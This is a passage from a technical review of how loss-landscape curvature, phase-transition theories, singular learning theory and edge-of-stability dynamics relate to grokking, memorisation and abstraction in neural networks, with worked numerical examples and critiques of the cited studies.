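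The edit weakened the language model's factual recall and mathematics as well as its recitation. Logical reasoning stayed at 95–106% of its original level, and answering questions from a supplied text at 93–99%. Answering factual questions from memory fell to 74–86%. Recall of rare facts fell most, with accuracy on the chief executives of companies down by 78%. Mathematics fell to 66–74%. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning up to the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260.

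Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arithmetic suffered because the model had memorised individual sums or because exact calculation depends on specialised mechanisms that few other inputs use. A direction that looks flat on average may therefore support a precise skill as well as a memorised passage, so deleting it does not cleanly separate memorisation from abstraction.

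They also do not claim to have erased the memories. Moving the starting point of the prompt increased the average length of text the edited model recited from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens (words or parts of words), and they expect that further training could restore some memorised text.

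## Theories that predict abrupt change

Experiments on trained networks can show that a change was abrupt, but they rarely explain why. Four lines of theory offer explanations, each based on a model simple enough to analyse on paper. They differ in what has to vary for the change to happen: the strength of regularisation, the ratio of data to input dimension, the number of training examples, or training time. Aljaafari and colleagues' claim is about training time, so a transition in another variable supports it only if there is a reason to connect that variable to training time.

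### Regularisation and accuracy regimes

L2 regularisation adds β‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and β sets the strength of the penalty. In plain gradient descent it has the same effect as weight decay. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, trained small networks with one or two hidden layers to predict one or two numbers from correlated inputs. After training a network to convergence, they raised β slightly and continued training from the same weights. They repeated this until the weights had shrunk almost to zero and the network ignored its input.

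With one output, the network lost its accuracy at a single critical β. With two outputs, there was also an earlier transition, and a classifier of handwritten digits had five in total. Ersoy and Wiesner interpret the transitions as the growing penalty pushing the network from one basin to the next in the error landscape (the loss without the penalty), where separate basins have different accuracy.

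To connect the transitions with geometry, they computed the Ricci scalar, a measure of the intrinsic curvature of a surface. Where the gradient of the error is zero, it reduces to

R = (Tr H)² − Tr(H²),

where H is the Hessian of the error alone. This is the sum of the products of all pairs of different eigenvalues, with each pair counted twice. Eigenvalues of 3 and 2 give R = 25 − 13 = 12. A single eigenvalue of 100 with all the others at zero gives R = 0, however steep that one direction is. The Ricci scalar is therefore yet another meaning of "curvature", and a change in it need not match a change in sharpness or in the Hessian trace.

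In the regression tasks, the Ricci scalar changed at the same values of β as the accuracy. In their abstract, Ersoy and Wiesner extend this to handwritten digits and to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a noisy code. But they report only loss and accuracy for the digits, and only the autoencoder's error on the same kind of artificial data. The evidence for a link with curvature therefore comes from the small regression tasks.

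A chain of L weights shows where the transitions come from. Suppose that the weights multiply together to give λ, and that the best value of λ for the data is η. For a given product, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when every weight equals λ^(1/L), which makes the sum Lλ^(2/L). With a penalty of β/2 on each squared weight, the loss is

½(λ − η)² + (βL/2) λ^(2/L).

A network with one hidden layer has L = 2, so the penalty is βλ. The minimum is at λ = η − β and falls continuously to zero as β rises to η, which is a second-order transition. With two hidden layers, L = 3 and the penalty has infinite slope at λ = 0, so λ = 0 is a local minimum at every positive β. For η = 0.8, a second minimum exists at positive λ until β reaches about 0.351. The two minima have equal loss at β ≈ 0.295, where the λ with the lowest loss jumps from 0.4 to zero, so this is a first-order transition with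 coexisting states.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, apply this analysis to deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. There the loss splits into one such term for each independent feature of the data, so each feature has its own transition. (Their printed loss omits the factor L, but their equation for its minima includes it.)

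Published statements about the order of the transition conflict. The abstracts of the 2025 paper and of a workshop paper, Ersoy and Wiesner's *Exploring L2-Phase Transitions on Error Landscapes*, describe it as first-order with one hidden layer and second-order with two or more. The results in the body of the 2025 paper show the opposite, with a smooth change for one hidden layer and a jump for two. The 2026 derivation matches those results, so the abstracts almost certainly have the orders reversed.

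#### The hysteresis test

If two states coexist, the outcome should depend on where training starts. Ersoy and Wiesner compared networks that inherited their weights from a slightly lower β with networks that started from random weights. The randomly started networks lost accuracy at a lower β, and close to the transition some of them found the accurate solution while others ended up at zero, which is good evidence for coexistence. A full hysteresis test would also sweep β back down. In the chain model, a network at λ = 0 should never leave without noise, so the downward sweep would probably be informative.

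Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, explain the jumps by the shape of the error. In one dimension, two minima of the regularised loss must have a maximum between them, where the loss curves downwards. The regularisation penalty only adds upward curvature, so the error itself must curve downwards there. In many dimensions, the maximum becomes a saddle.

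They tested this on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Three networks that began at different minima went through the same five main transitions at the same distances from the origin, losing the ability to recognise particular digits at each one. As a network approached the fourth transition, one of the 50 Hessian eigenvalues they tracked dropped below zero, as the explanation requires. The order in which digits disappear shows that the regimes correspond to something in the data. But losing digits is not a shift between memorisation and abstraction, because a network that recognises six digits may represent them just as abstractly as one that recognises ten.

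#### Grokking as a trapped state

None of this involves training time, because Ersoy and colleagues trained each network to convergence before changing β. The 2026 paper makes the connection by holding β fixed and asking how long a network stays in the worse of two coexisting states. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from small batches of data, so its steps are noisy, and the noise can eventually carry the network over the barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner borrow the Arrhenius law from chemistry, which gives the average escape time τ as

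log τ = log τ₀ + ΔE/T,

where ΔE is the height of the barrier and the effective temperature T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

They tested this on a three-layer linear network that had to learn two features. From random weights, it learned both in about 10 epochs. When they first trained it under a stronger penalty, so that it began with only one feature, it went about 5,500 epochs without learning the other and then learned it suddenly. A network that began with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in 1/T (R² = 0.991). The fitted barrier was 0.15, about 50 times the lowest barrier they calculated from the loss. They attribute the difference to the network's 170 dimensions.

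The value of β in these runs is also uncertain, because it is 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in a figure caption. In the chain model, the state without the weaker feature (η = 0.8) already has the lower loss at β = 0.32. Either the smaller value is correct or the penalty was scaled differently in the experiments.

A more serious objection is that Ersoy and Wiesner had to build the trap. Power and colleagues discovered grokking in networks that start from random weights, but Ersoy and Wiesner's network learned without delay when it started that way. The trapped network also hasn't fitted its training data. Even in a version with only 25 training examples, where test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs, training error was also on a plateau and fell further when the network escaped. Ersoy and Wiesner argue that grokking may therefore not require memorisation, and that what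 looks like memorisation may be partial progress through a series of features. Their experiment reproduces the delay and the jump, but it doesn't meet the usual definition of grokking.

Ersoy and Wiesner also mention a conflicting result. Rubin and colleagues compared grokking to a first-order transition with an entropy barrier, meaning that the better solutions are hard to find because they are rare. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a barrier, found none, and proposed a slow relaxation like that of glass. Their finding does not rule out Ersoy and Wiesner's barrier, which is one of loss, but it does show that a long delay can have other causes. Testing the predictions of Ersoy and Wiesner's theory would help to decide the matter. For example, the delay should be longer in deeper networks, and doubling the batch size should have the same effect on it as halving the learning rate.

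### Enough data to reveal a direction

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study a delay that occurs without a specially prepared starting point. Each input is a list of d independent random numbers, but the answer depends on only a few hidden directions in d-dimensional space. A two-layer network must find those directions from n examples, and only its first layer learns. In the analysis, n and d grow together at a fixed ratio δ = n/d, which is the control variable.

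Some hidden directions are easy to learn because the answer helps predict which way along the direction an input lies. The gradient then points partly towards the direction, and the network begins to learn it within a few steps. A direction is hard when the answer doesn't help predict this. For example, if the answer is z², where z is the input's position along the hidden direction, then z = 2 and z = −2 give the same answer, and no function of the answer correlates with z. Montanari and Wang prove that when d is large, the network's weights remain almost perpendicular to the hard directions after any fixed number of steps.

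A simplified case shows how curvature can help where the gradient cannot. Suppose the network computes (θ·x)², the right answer is z², where z is the component of x along the hidden direction, and the loss is half the squared error. At θ = 0 the gradient is zero, and the Hessian is the average of −2z²xxᵀ over the data. The average of z⁴ is 3, and the average of z² times the square of any other coordinate is 1, so the curvature is −6 along the hidden direction and −2 along every direction perpendicular to it. The loss therefore falls fastest along the hidden direction, which is the one the network needs to find.

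With limited data, random variation between examples spreads the eigenvalues out and can hide this signal. Montanari and Wang calculate the Hessian's spectrum after the early phase of large gradients. Below a critical δ, no eigenvector stands out along the hard directions. Above it, separate negative eigenvalues appear, with eigenvectors that point partly towards the hard directions. The network can then learn by moving along these eigenvectors to lower the loss.

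The slide starts slowly. In d dimensions, a random starting point has an overlap of only about 1/√d with any given direction. If d = 5,000 and the overlap grows by 1% per step, it takes about 430 steps to become substantial. If it grows by 0.1% per step, it takes about 4,300. The growth rate depends on the gap between the negative eigenvalue and the other eigenvalues, which shrinks to zero at the critical δ. The theory therefore predicts no learning of hard directions below the threshold, very long delays just above it and shorter delays with more data. This fits Power and colleagues' finding that networks took much longer to grok with slightly less training data.

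For a single-neuron network on the z² task, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension, which agrees well with simulations in up to 4,000 dimensions. This is the threshold for gradient descent from a random start, and it is about 12 times the 0.5 examples per dimension that the best known algorithms need. Starting the same neuron from a good initial estimate reduced the amount of data it needed about fivefold.

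In one run with 5,000 dimensions and 87,500 examples, training loss fell first while test loss stayed near its initial value. Later the neuron aligned with the hidden direction and the gap between the two losses closed. Montanari and Wang call this grokking. However, both losses levelled off at about 0.6, so the neuron never fitted its training data exactly.

The results about the Hessian are rigorous for any fixed number of steps. The claim that the network then follows the negative direction over a period that grows with log d is heuristic, but simulations support it. The theory also covers only unstructured random inputs, which are very different from language.

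The theory could explain Xu's finding that strongly negative eigenvalues also occur in networks that never grok, because it holds that negative curvature helps only if its direction overlaps with something the task requires. Measuring that overlap would be a better test than measuring the eigenvalue alone. This should be possible for modular addition, because researchers already know the circular mechanism that the network has to build.

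### Sample size and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. It is defined using the region of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

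If the loss is w², the region within ε of the minimum has a width proportional to ε^½, so the LLC, λ, is ½. If the loss is 100w², the region is ten times narrower but still shrinks as ε^½, so λ is the same. If the loss is w⁴, λ is ¼, and a completely flat direction contributes nothing. When the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest, the LLC is therefore half the number of quadratic directions, however steeply the loss rises in them. This is why the LLC can disagree with the Hessian trace, which depends only on steepness.

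The LLC matters because of the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that results from combining a prior with n training examples. The posterior weight of a region around a solution with loss L is roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum, and that volume shrinks as n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c,

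where c changes little with n. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Since nL grows faster than λ log n, a simple solution with a high loss can dominate at small n and give way to a more complex one with a lower loss as n increases.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this on a network small enough to solve. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The network compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two, and is trained to restore the original six. Each of the six has an arrow in a two-dimensional plane, and in good solutions the arrows of the numbers the network represents point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon solution represents five of the numbers and omits the sixth, while the hexagon solution represents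 all six.

The hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The LLC follows from a count of directions, since the network has 18 weights and biases, and rotating the whole figure changes nothing, which leaves 17 directions in which the loss rises. The pentagon leaves three more directions free, so its LLC is 7, and its loss is 0.06874. Without the constant c, the free energies are:

| Training examples | Pentagon | Hexagon |
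|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

The preference switches at about n = 445, where 0.02055n = 1.5 log n. Chen and colleagues add an estimate of c based on the prior, which favours the pentagon because its weights are smaller, and predict a switch at n = 601. When they sampled from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

This agreement depends on how the loss is scaled. The losses in the table are mean squared errors, but the probability model that Chen and colleagues state multiplies the squared error by ½. Including this factor would halve both losses and move the predicted switch to about 1,010 examples, or about 1,320 with their estimate of c. Since the observed switch was at 600 to 700 examples, their sampling probably used the loss without the ½. Their estimate of c is also incomplete, because it leaves out the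 steepness of the loss around each solution. The theory correctly predicts that a switch occurs and roughly where, but the close match between 601 and the observed range adds little evidence for it.

#### Why a Bayesian transition is not an event in training

In this theory, n is the number of training examples, not training steps, and it normally stays fixed during a training run because the dataset does. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish Bayesian transitions, in which the posterior shifts as n grows, from dynamical transitions, in which SGD leaves one plateau of the loss and drops to another.

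They trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting close to a square arrangement to make transitions easier to see. Most of the 30 runs made no transition. In those that did, each drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC, and one typical sequence went from a square to a pentagon. But they never saw SGD make the most prominent Bayesian transition in their model, from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the free energy calculated with their estimate of c favours the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1 at that sample size.

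Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition, though not the reverse. Their calculations support the hypothesis for most of the transitions they observed but are inconclusive for two at small n, where the formula is least reliable.

In all these transitions, complexity rises as loss falls. This is the reverse of a collapse, and it fits poorly with a shift from memorisation to a simpler rule. Suppose a network has memorised its training data and a rule with a lower LLC fits the data equally well. Ignoring constants, the rule has the lower free energy at every sample size n, so increasing n cannot cause a switch from memorisation to the rule. The theory can explain why the rule is the better solution, but the delay before the network learns it must come from the training process.

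### An exact solution for the growth of abstraction

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) presents the only one of these theories that includes abstraction itself in its equations. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. Within each colour, subtracting the average representation of the circles from that of the squares gives a vector for shape. The paper defines the abstraction of shape, α, as the cosine of the angle between the red and blue vectors. If α = 1, the network represents shape in the same direction for both colours, and if α = 0, the two directions are perpendicular.

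This definition is much more precise than those most studies of training use, and it has a practical meaning. When a classifier trained to tell red squares from red circles is tested on blue ones, its error falls as α rises, provided that the two shapes stay equally far apart relative to the random variation within each class.

The model is a two-layer linear network whose output layer is always optimal for the current representations. Yang and colleagues also assume that the data treat the two shapes alike and the two colours alike. The network's representations then split into independent components. One, with strength p, encodes shape in the same way for both colours. Another, with strength q, encodes an interaction, which separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. The two shape vectors are the sum and the difference of these perpendicular components, so

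α = (p − q)/(p + q).

With p and q measured in units that depend on the penalty on the output weights, they grow according to

dp/dt = 2k₁p/(1 + p)² and dq/dt = 2k₂q/(1 + q)²,

where k₁ and k₂ say how strongly each component appears in the inputs and targets together. If shape is the stronger signal, the ratio r = k₂/k₁ is less than 1.

While both strengths are small, p grows exponentially at a faster rate than q, and α rises towards 1. Once p is large, the factor (1 + p)² slows its growth and q starts to catch up. Much later, p² grows in proportion to k₁ and q² in proportion to k₂, so q/p settles at √r and abstraction ends at

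α = (1 − √r)/(1 + √r).

Yang and colleagues prove that abstraction, α, overshoots this final value if it starts below it. α rises as long as 1 + q is greater than √r(1 + p). When α reaches its final value, q equals √r·p, so the left side is 1 + √r·p, which is greater than the right side, √r + √r·p. α is therefore still rising when it reaches its final value, and it must later fall back to it.

How far it overshoots depends on the size of the initial weights. For r = ¼, Yang and colleagues' equations give the following peaks when p and q start out equal:

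| Starting value of p and q | Highest abstraction | Final abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.996 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

With very small initial weights, α also stays close to 1 for a time that grows with the logarithm of 1 over the starting value. A researcher who stopped training during that period would conclude that the network had settled permanently on an abstract representation.

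The timing is an even bigger problem for attempts to date abstraction by a change in the loss. In the first row of the table, α reaches 0.9 when p is only about 0.005, and by then the loss associated with shape has fallen by about 0.5%. The shape vectors are nearly parallel at that point but still tiny, so a classifier would struggle to use them if the representations also varied for other reasons. A network can therefore pass a test of abstraction based on angles well before it can make much use of the abstraction. These equations also contain no phase transition, since every quantity changes smoothly with time.

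Results from small image classifiers support several of the predictions. In residual networks trained to recognise shapes and colours, larger initial weights lowered the peak in abstraction, and deeper networks finished training with more abstraction. Abstraction in a convolutional network also rose and fell during training, and settled well below 1. The theory changes considerably with ReLU activations, because final abstraction depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

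Yang and colleagues also prove that in very wide two-layer networks, ReLU and one S-shaped activation function cannot increase positive abstraction. In the open language model Gemma 4, temporarily removing one layer's activation function increased abstraction for all 18 translation concepts they tested, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish equivalent.

### Curvature when the network learns

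None of the four theories predicts that total curvature collapses at the onset of abstraction, and some of them imply the opposite.

In the chain of three weights behind the L2 transitions, the trace of the error's Hessian is 3λ^(4/3) when the weights are equal and their product is λ. The trace is zero before the chain has learned anything and about 2.2 once λ reaches 0.8. The penalty adds the same amount in both states, so learning the feature makes the landscape more curved by this measure. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) describe the transitions as curvature drops, but their experiments increased the regularisation, so a drop would accompany a loss of accuracy.

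In Montanari and Wang's account, the important event is that a few negative eigenvalues appear before the network learns. This broadly agrees with Xu's report that curvature grows before networks grok. Here too, the trace would rise if those eigenvalues later vanished and nothing else changed.

Singular learning theory makes no firm prediction about the trace, because the LLC does not depend on steepness. In Chen and colleagues' model, going from the pentagon to the hexagon turns three flat directions into curved ones. That would tend to increase total curvature unless the other directions became flatter.

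In Yang and colleagues' model, curvature does fall, but while abstraction is declining rather than while it is rising. Along the direction in weight space that strengthens the shape component, the second derivative of their loss is proportional to (3p − 1)/(1 + p)³. This is negative at first, peaks at p = 1 and then declines towards zero. In the second row of the table above, abstraction peaks at almost the same point, p ≈ 1.1. By p = 20, the curvature in that direction has dropped to about 3% of its peak, and abstraction has fallen from 0.90 to 0.39.

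## Curvature in ordinary training: step size, confidence and lost plasticity

Curvature changes a great deal during ordinary training, whether or not a network is forming abstractions. Step size limits how sharp the surrounding loss landscape can be, and growing confidence flattens the loss even on examples that the network has merely memorised. In networks trained on a long series of tasks, curvature can also collapse as the network loses its ability to learn. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before they can treat a fall in curvature as a sign of abstraction.

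### The stability limit

Suppose that the loss near a minimum is ½hx², where x is the distance from the minimum along one direction and h is the curvature. The gradient is hx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which for positive h means h is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weights jump across the minimum and land half as far away on the other side. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance has grown 117-fold.

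A quadratic loss with many weights splits into one such equation for each eigenvector of the Hessian. The sharpest direction becomes unstable first, so the limit applies to sharpness rather than to the Hessian trace. For example, a thousand directions with a curvature of 199 would all be stable at this learning rate. Along a direction of negative curvature, the factor is greater than 1 at any learning rate, so smaller steps slow the escape but don't prevent it.

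### Progressive sharpening and sudden flattening

Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that networks typically train near this limit without diverging, according to *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). When gradient descent used the whole training set at every step, sharpness tended to rise until it was close to 2/η, a process called progressive sharpening. It then hovered there, at the so-called edge of stability. The loss no longer fell at every step but kept falling over longer periods. Sharpness often dips briefly before it rises, according to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026).

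*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise. At a learning rate of 0.01, a network that starts with a sharpness of 50 can sharpen, while one that starts at 500 must become flatter to train stably. Sharpness could therefore rise or fall with the same architecture and data, depending on the initial weights and the step size.

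The two-weight loss ½yx², with y positive, shows how training can cross the limit without diverging. The curvature along x is y, and each step of gradient descent lowers y by ηx²/2. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and training starts at y = 210 and x = 1. At first x swings from side to side, growing by about 10% per step, while y barely moves. After 35 steps the swings have reached about 15 and have pulled y down to the limit of 200. They then die away, leaving y at about 189. The curvature has fallen by a tenth, even though the example contains no data from which to learn an abstraction.

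Real networks go through similar episodes. *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (Wang and Roberts, 2025) follows one in a small network learning to classify pictures of clothing. Sharpness reached the limit at epoch 131, and the weights began to oscillate increasingly widely. Near epoch 149 sharpness fell suddenly, and by epoch 154 training was stable again. Then the cycle restarted. When Wang and Roberts blocked updates along directions with curvature above 2/η, training became stable, which is good evidence that overshooting causes these episodes. They suggest that the sharpest directions rotate during an instability until the weights happen to reach a flatter region. They derive such rotations for simplified networks, but their explanation of the sudden flattening in the real network is still a conjecture.

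Wang and Roberts also found that learning rates high enough to cause instabilities led to flatter solutions and better generalisation, and that a high rate early in training had lasting benefits. This makes correlations between flatness and test performance harder to interpret. If a high learning rate produces both, they will be correlated across runs with different learning rates even if flatness itself doesn't help.

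### Learning-rate schedules and language models

Most large training runs raise the learning rate from near zero to its peak during warm-up, which lowers the stability limit, and then reduce the rate during decay, which raises the limit again. A decay from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit from 200 to 2,000, so sharpness can increase tenfold late in training simply because the steps are smaller.

The limit also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for language models, scales each weight's step separately. The relevant curvature is then that of the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian rescaled to match those step sizes. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give the limit for its largest eigenvalue as

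(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the weight decay and β₁ says how much of the previous steps' direction Adam retains. With the common setting β₁ = 0.9 and negligible weight decay, this is 38/η. Adam's limit does not apply directly to the ordinary Hessian, so a study that measures only the ordinary Hessian cannot tell how close the network is to instability.

In small language models, Kalra and colleagues found that preconditioned sharpness followed the learning-rate schedule closely, falling during warm-up, staying at the limit while the learning rate was constant and rising again during decay. For larger models they used critical sharpness, which takes less computation to measure. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss. Finding that rate takes only five or six evaluations of the loss, using different step lengths in the direction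 the optimiser is about to move.

They applied this to checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, which trained on 4 trillion tokens. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early on, then rose for the rest of pretraining and the shorter stage that followed. Kalra and colleagues had expected the long rise because the learning rate declined continuously after 2,000 steps of warm-up. Curvature rose for most of training, although the beginning of the run, taken alone, looks like a curvature collapse.

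For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, with the most weight on directions where the gradient is large. It can therefore differ from sharpness, and the choice of measure affects whether a change looks abrupt. When Kalra and colleagues trained small image classifiers on the full dataset at every step, sharpness climbed gradually to the limit, while critical sharpness stayed almost level and then jumped. Other estimates that need little compute may track sharpness more closely. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes one, based on small changes to the weights, that stayed close to the true value throughout the pretraining of a model with 14 million weights.

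Sharpness can now be measured at every training step in models with billions of weights. *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, ICLR 2026) finds the sharpest direction by power iteration, the same repeated multiplication that Xu used for the lowest eigenvalue. That direction usually turns by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) between training steps, so each search starts from the previous answer and needs only about five multiplications.

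One experiment used the same high learning rate to train models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, the largest with 3 billion weights. Curvature stayed low in the 8-layer model, which trained smoothly. In the two deeper models, curvature spiked during warm-up and training diverged. Curvature spikes like those in the TRACE experiments may therefore be signs of unstable training rather than of a network reorganising its representations. The result also complicates comparisons between the three TRACE model sizes, because the models differed in depth.

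Ramasinghe and colleagues then tested the effect of depth by keeping half of the layers inactive until warm-up had finished and activating them afterwards in four groups. With this method, a 16-layer model with 1 billion weights trained stably at a learning rate that made the ordinary version diverge on two of three text collections. Depth can evidently affect whether training is stable, and curvature is a plausible reason.

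Language models often, but not always, train at the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they built a quadratic approximation of the local loss, cancelled its negative curvature and simulated training on it at a range of learning rates. At many checkpoints, the actual learning rate was close to the highest at which the simulated training remained stable. The two rates were no longer close after a large enough cut in the actual learning rate, or when the batches were small.

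The lowest eigenvalue was negative in all of Cai and colleagues' pretraining runs, although after warm-up it was less than a tenth the size of the largest. They point out that measurements of it are biased. Suppose one batch has curvatures of 1 and −1 along two directions, and another has −1 and 1 along the same two. Each batch has a lowest eigenvalue of −1, but the average of their Hessians is zero. An estimate from a single batch therefore exaggerates negative curvature on average, and by the same reasoning it exaggerates sharpness. The size of the error depends on how much the batches differ, which may change during training.

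Under Muon, a newer optimiser, different measures of curvature level off at different times. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has roughly the same strength in every direction. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a version without momentum in models of up to 1 billion weights. A form of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled off near 2/η. In models with 130 million weights, the curvature along the direction of the update reached a separate limit earlier.

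### How confidence flattens the loss

A classifier with two possible answers computes a score z and converts it into a probability of "yes", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The usual training loss, logistic loss, is −log p when the right answer is "yes". Its second derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the loss becomes almost flat as the network grows sure of its answer, with curvature falling from 0.25 when the network is undecided (p = 0.5) to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

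This carries over to the Hessian. If the label y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", each example contributes

p(1 − p)jjᵀ + (p − y)K,

where j is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights and K is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. As p approaches the label, both terms shrink towards zero, unless j and K grow fast enough to compensate. The formula takes no account of why the network gives the label a high probability. It may have found a rule, or it may have memorised a label that someone assigned at random.

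In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so j is the input and K is zero. Multiplying every weight by about 3.1 raises an example's probability from 0.9 to 0.999. Its curvature falls 90-fold, but the classifier's decisions don't change.

Rising confidence could explain much of the fall in curvature in the TRACE experiments. With many possible outputs, the counterpart of p(1 − p) is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This factor is almost 1 for a uniform guess among 9,000 words. The large TRACE model finished with a perplexity of 1.07, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.935 for the right word. That makes the factor at most 0.13. If nothing else in the Hessian changed, confidence alone would have lowered curvature about eightfold by the end of training. The study does not plot confidence beside curvature, so how much of this drop happened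 near the reported transition is unknown.

There is also evidence that confident memorisation does not always flatten the loss. In the modular arithmetic experiments of Han and colleagues, relative flatness improved only near the onset of generalisation, not during the memorisation plateau. Their measure includes the size of the weights and features, which may have grown enough to offset rising confidence. Their strong weight decay may also have limited confidence. The result would be stronger evidence for a link between flatness and generalisation if confidence had stayed constant while relative flatness improved.

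An experimenter could separate the two directly by removing the effect of confidence before measuring curvature. At each checkpoint, they could multiply all the output scores by a constant, chosen to keep average confidence the same throughout training, and compute the Hessian of the resulting loss. If curvature still fell, rising average confidence could not fully explain the fall.

### Collapse and the loss of plasticity

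In continual learning, a network trains on one task after another, starting each with the weights from the previous one. After many tasks it may lose plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) reported that loss of plasticity coincides with a fall in the rank of the Hessian at the start of a new task.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. In one experiment, each task was to distinguish two randomly chosen classes of photograph. At the start of the 50th task, the Hessian had a broad spread of positive eigenvalues. By the 300th, most of the spectrum had collapsed towards zero, leaving only a few isolated eigenvalues away from it. Networks with more eigenvalues above a small threshold at the start of a task tended to reach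 higher accuracy on it.

Their explanation uses a linearised network, in which gradient descent on a squared error shrinks each component of the error separately. After K steps at learning rate η, a component with eigenvalue λ has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)ᴷ of its original size. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a component with an eigenvalue of 1 almost disappears, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 keeps 90% of its size. Shrinking a component to a thousandth of its size in those steps requires an eigenvalue of about 0.7. If most of a new task's error lies along flatter directions, with eigenvalues below this, the network cannot learn the task in the time available.

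For classifiers, the same theory weights the eigenvalues by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, so confidence matters here too. With logistic loss, this derivative is p(1 − p), which is equally small at p = 0.001 and p = 0.999, so a network that carries its confidence over to a new task and is confidently wrong starts in a flat region. But the gradient with respect to the output, p − y, is then close to its largest possible size, so low curvature alone does not mean the network will learn slowly. The eigenvalue argument is therefore more convincing for squared error than for classifiers that start out confidently wrong.

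Prakash and colleagues tested a remedy that penalises large weights and rewards a high effective rank in the representations. It preserved plasticity on all four benchmarks, three with images and one with a simulated walking robot. The reward for effective rank alone failed on all four, and the weight penalty alone failed on the photograph task. These results support their account, although both parts of the remedy affect more than curvature. *SingularClip* (2026), which proposes another method of preventing spectral collapse, describes Prakash and colleagues' work as unifying several earlier remedies as ways of preserving curvature.

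These results complicate the idea that concentrated or vanishing curvature signals abstraction. Aljaafari and colleagues associate a low effective rank with abstraction, but in these experiments the networks that failed to learn had a spectrum with only a few large eigenvalues. The measurements differ, however, because the plasticity studies compute the Hessian on a new task before the network has trained on it, while TRACE computes it on the current task. To test a TRACE model on a new task, one could train copies from before and after the collapse on a new set of word combinations and compare how quickly they learn.

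### Curvature around examples and the early critical period

Research on image classifiers had already shown that curvature can fall while a network overfits. That research measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs rather than the weights, but confidence affects both. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* tracked the average curvature around the training images of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average rose until the network began to overfit, at about epoch 20, and then fell.

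The same paper explains the decline with a two-dimensional example of 30 training points in two classes, some with added noise. Curvature rises while the network moves the points to the correct side of its decision boundary. After that, the network can lower the loss only by increasing its confidence, and curvature falls although the boundary hardly changes. In the image classifiers, curvature fell only around the examples the network had fitted, while curvature around validation images rose throughout training. Anyone who measured curvature on training data alone could therefore have mistaken overfitting for progress.

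Zhou and colleagues describe early work by Achille and colleagues that identified a critical learning period early in training. Temporary exposure to corrupted data during this period permanently damages the network, but the network can recover from the same exposure later. An early fall in curvature may overlap with this period, but the overlap would not show which of the many changes happening then caused the fall.

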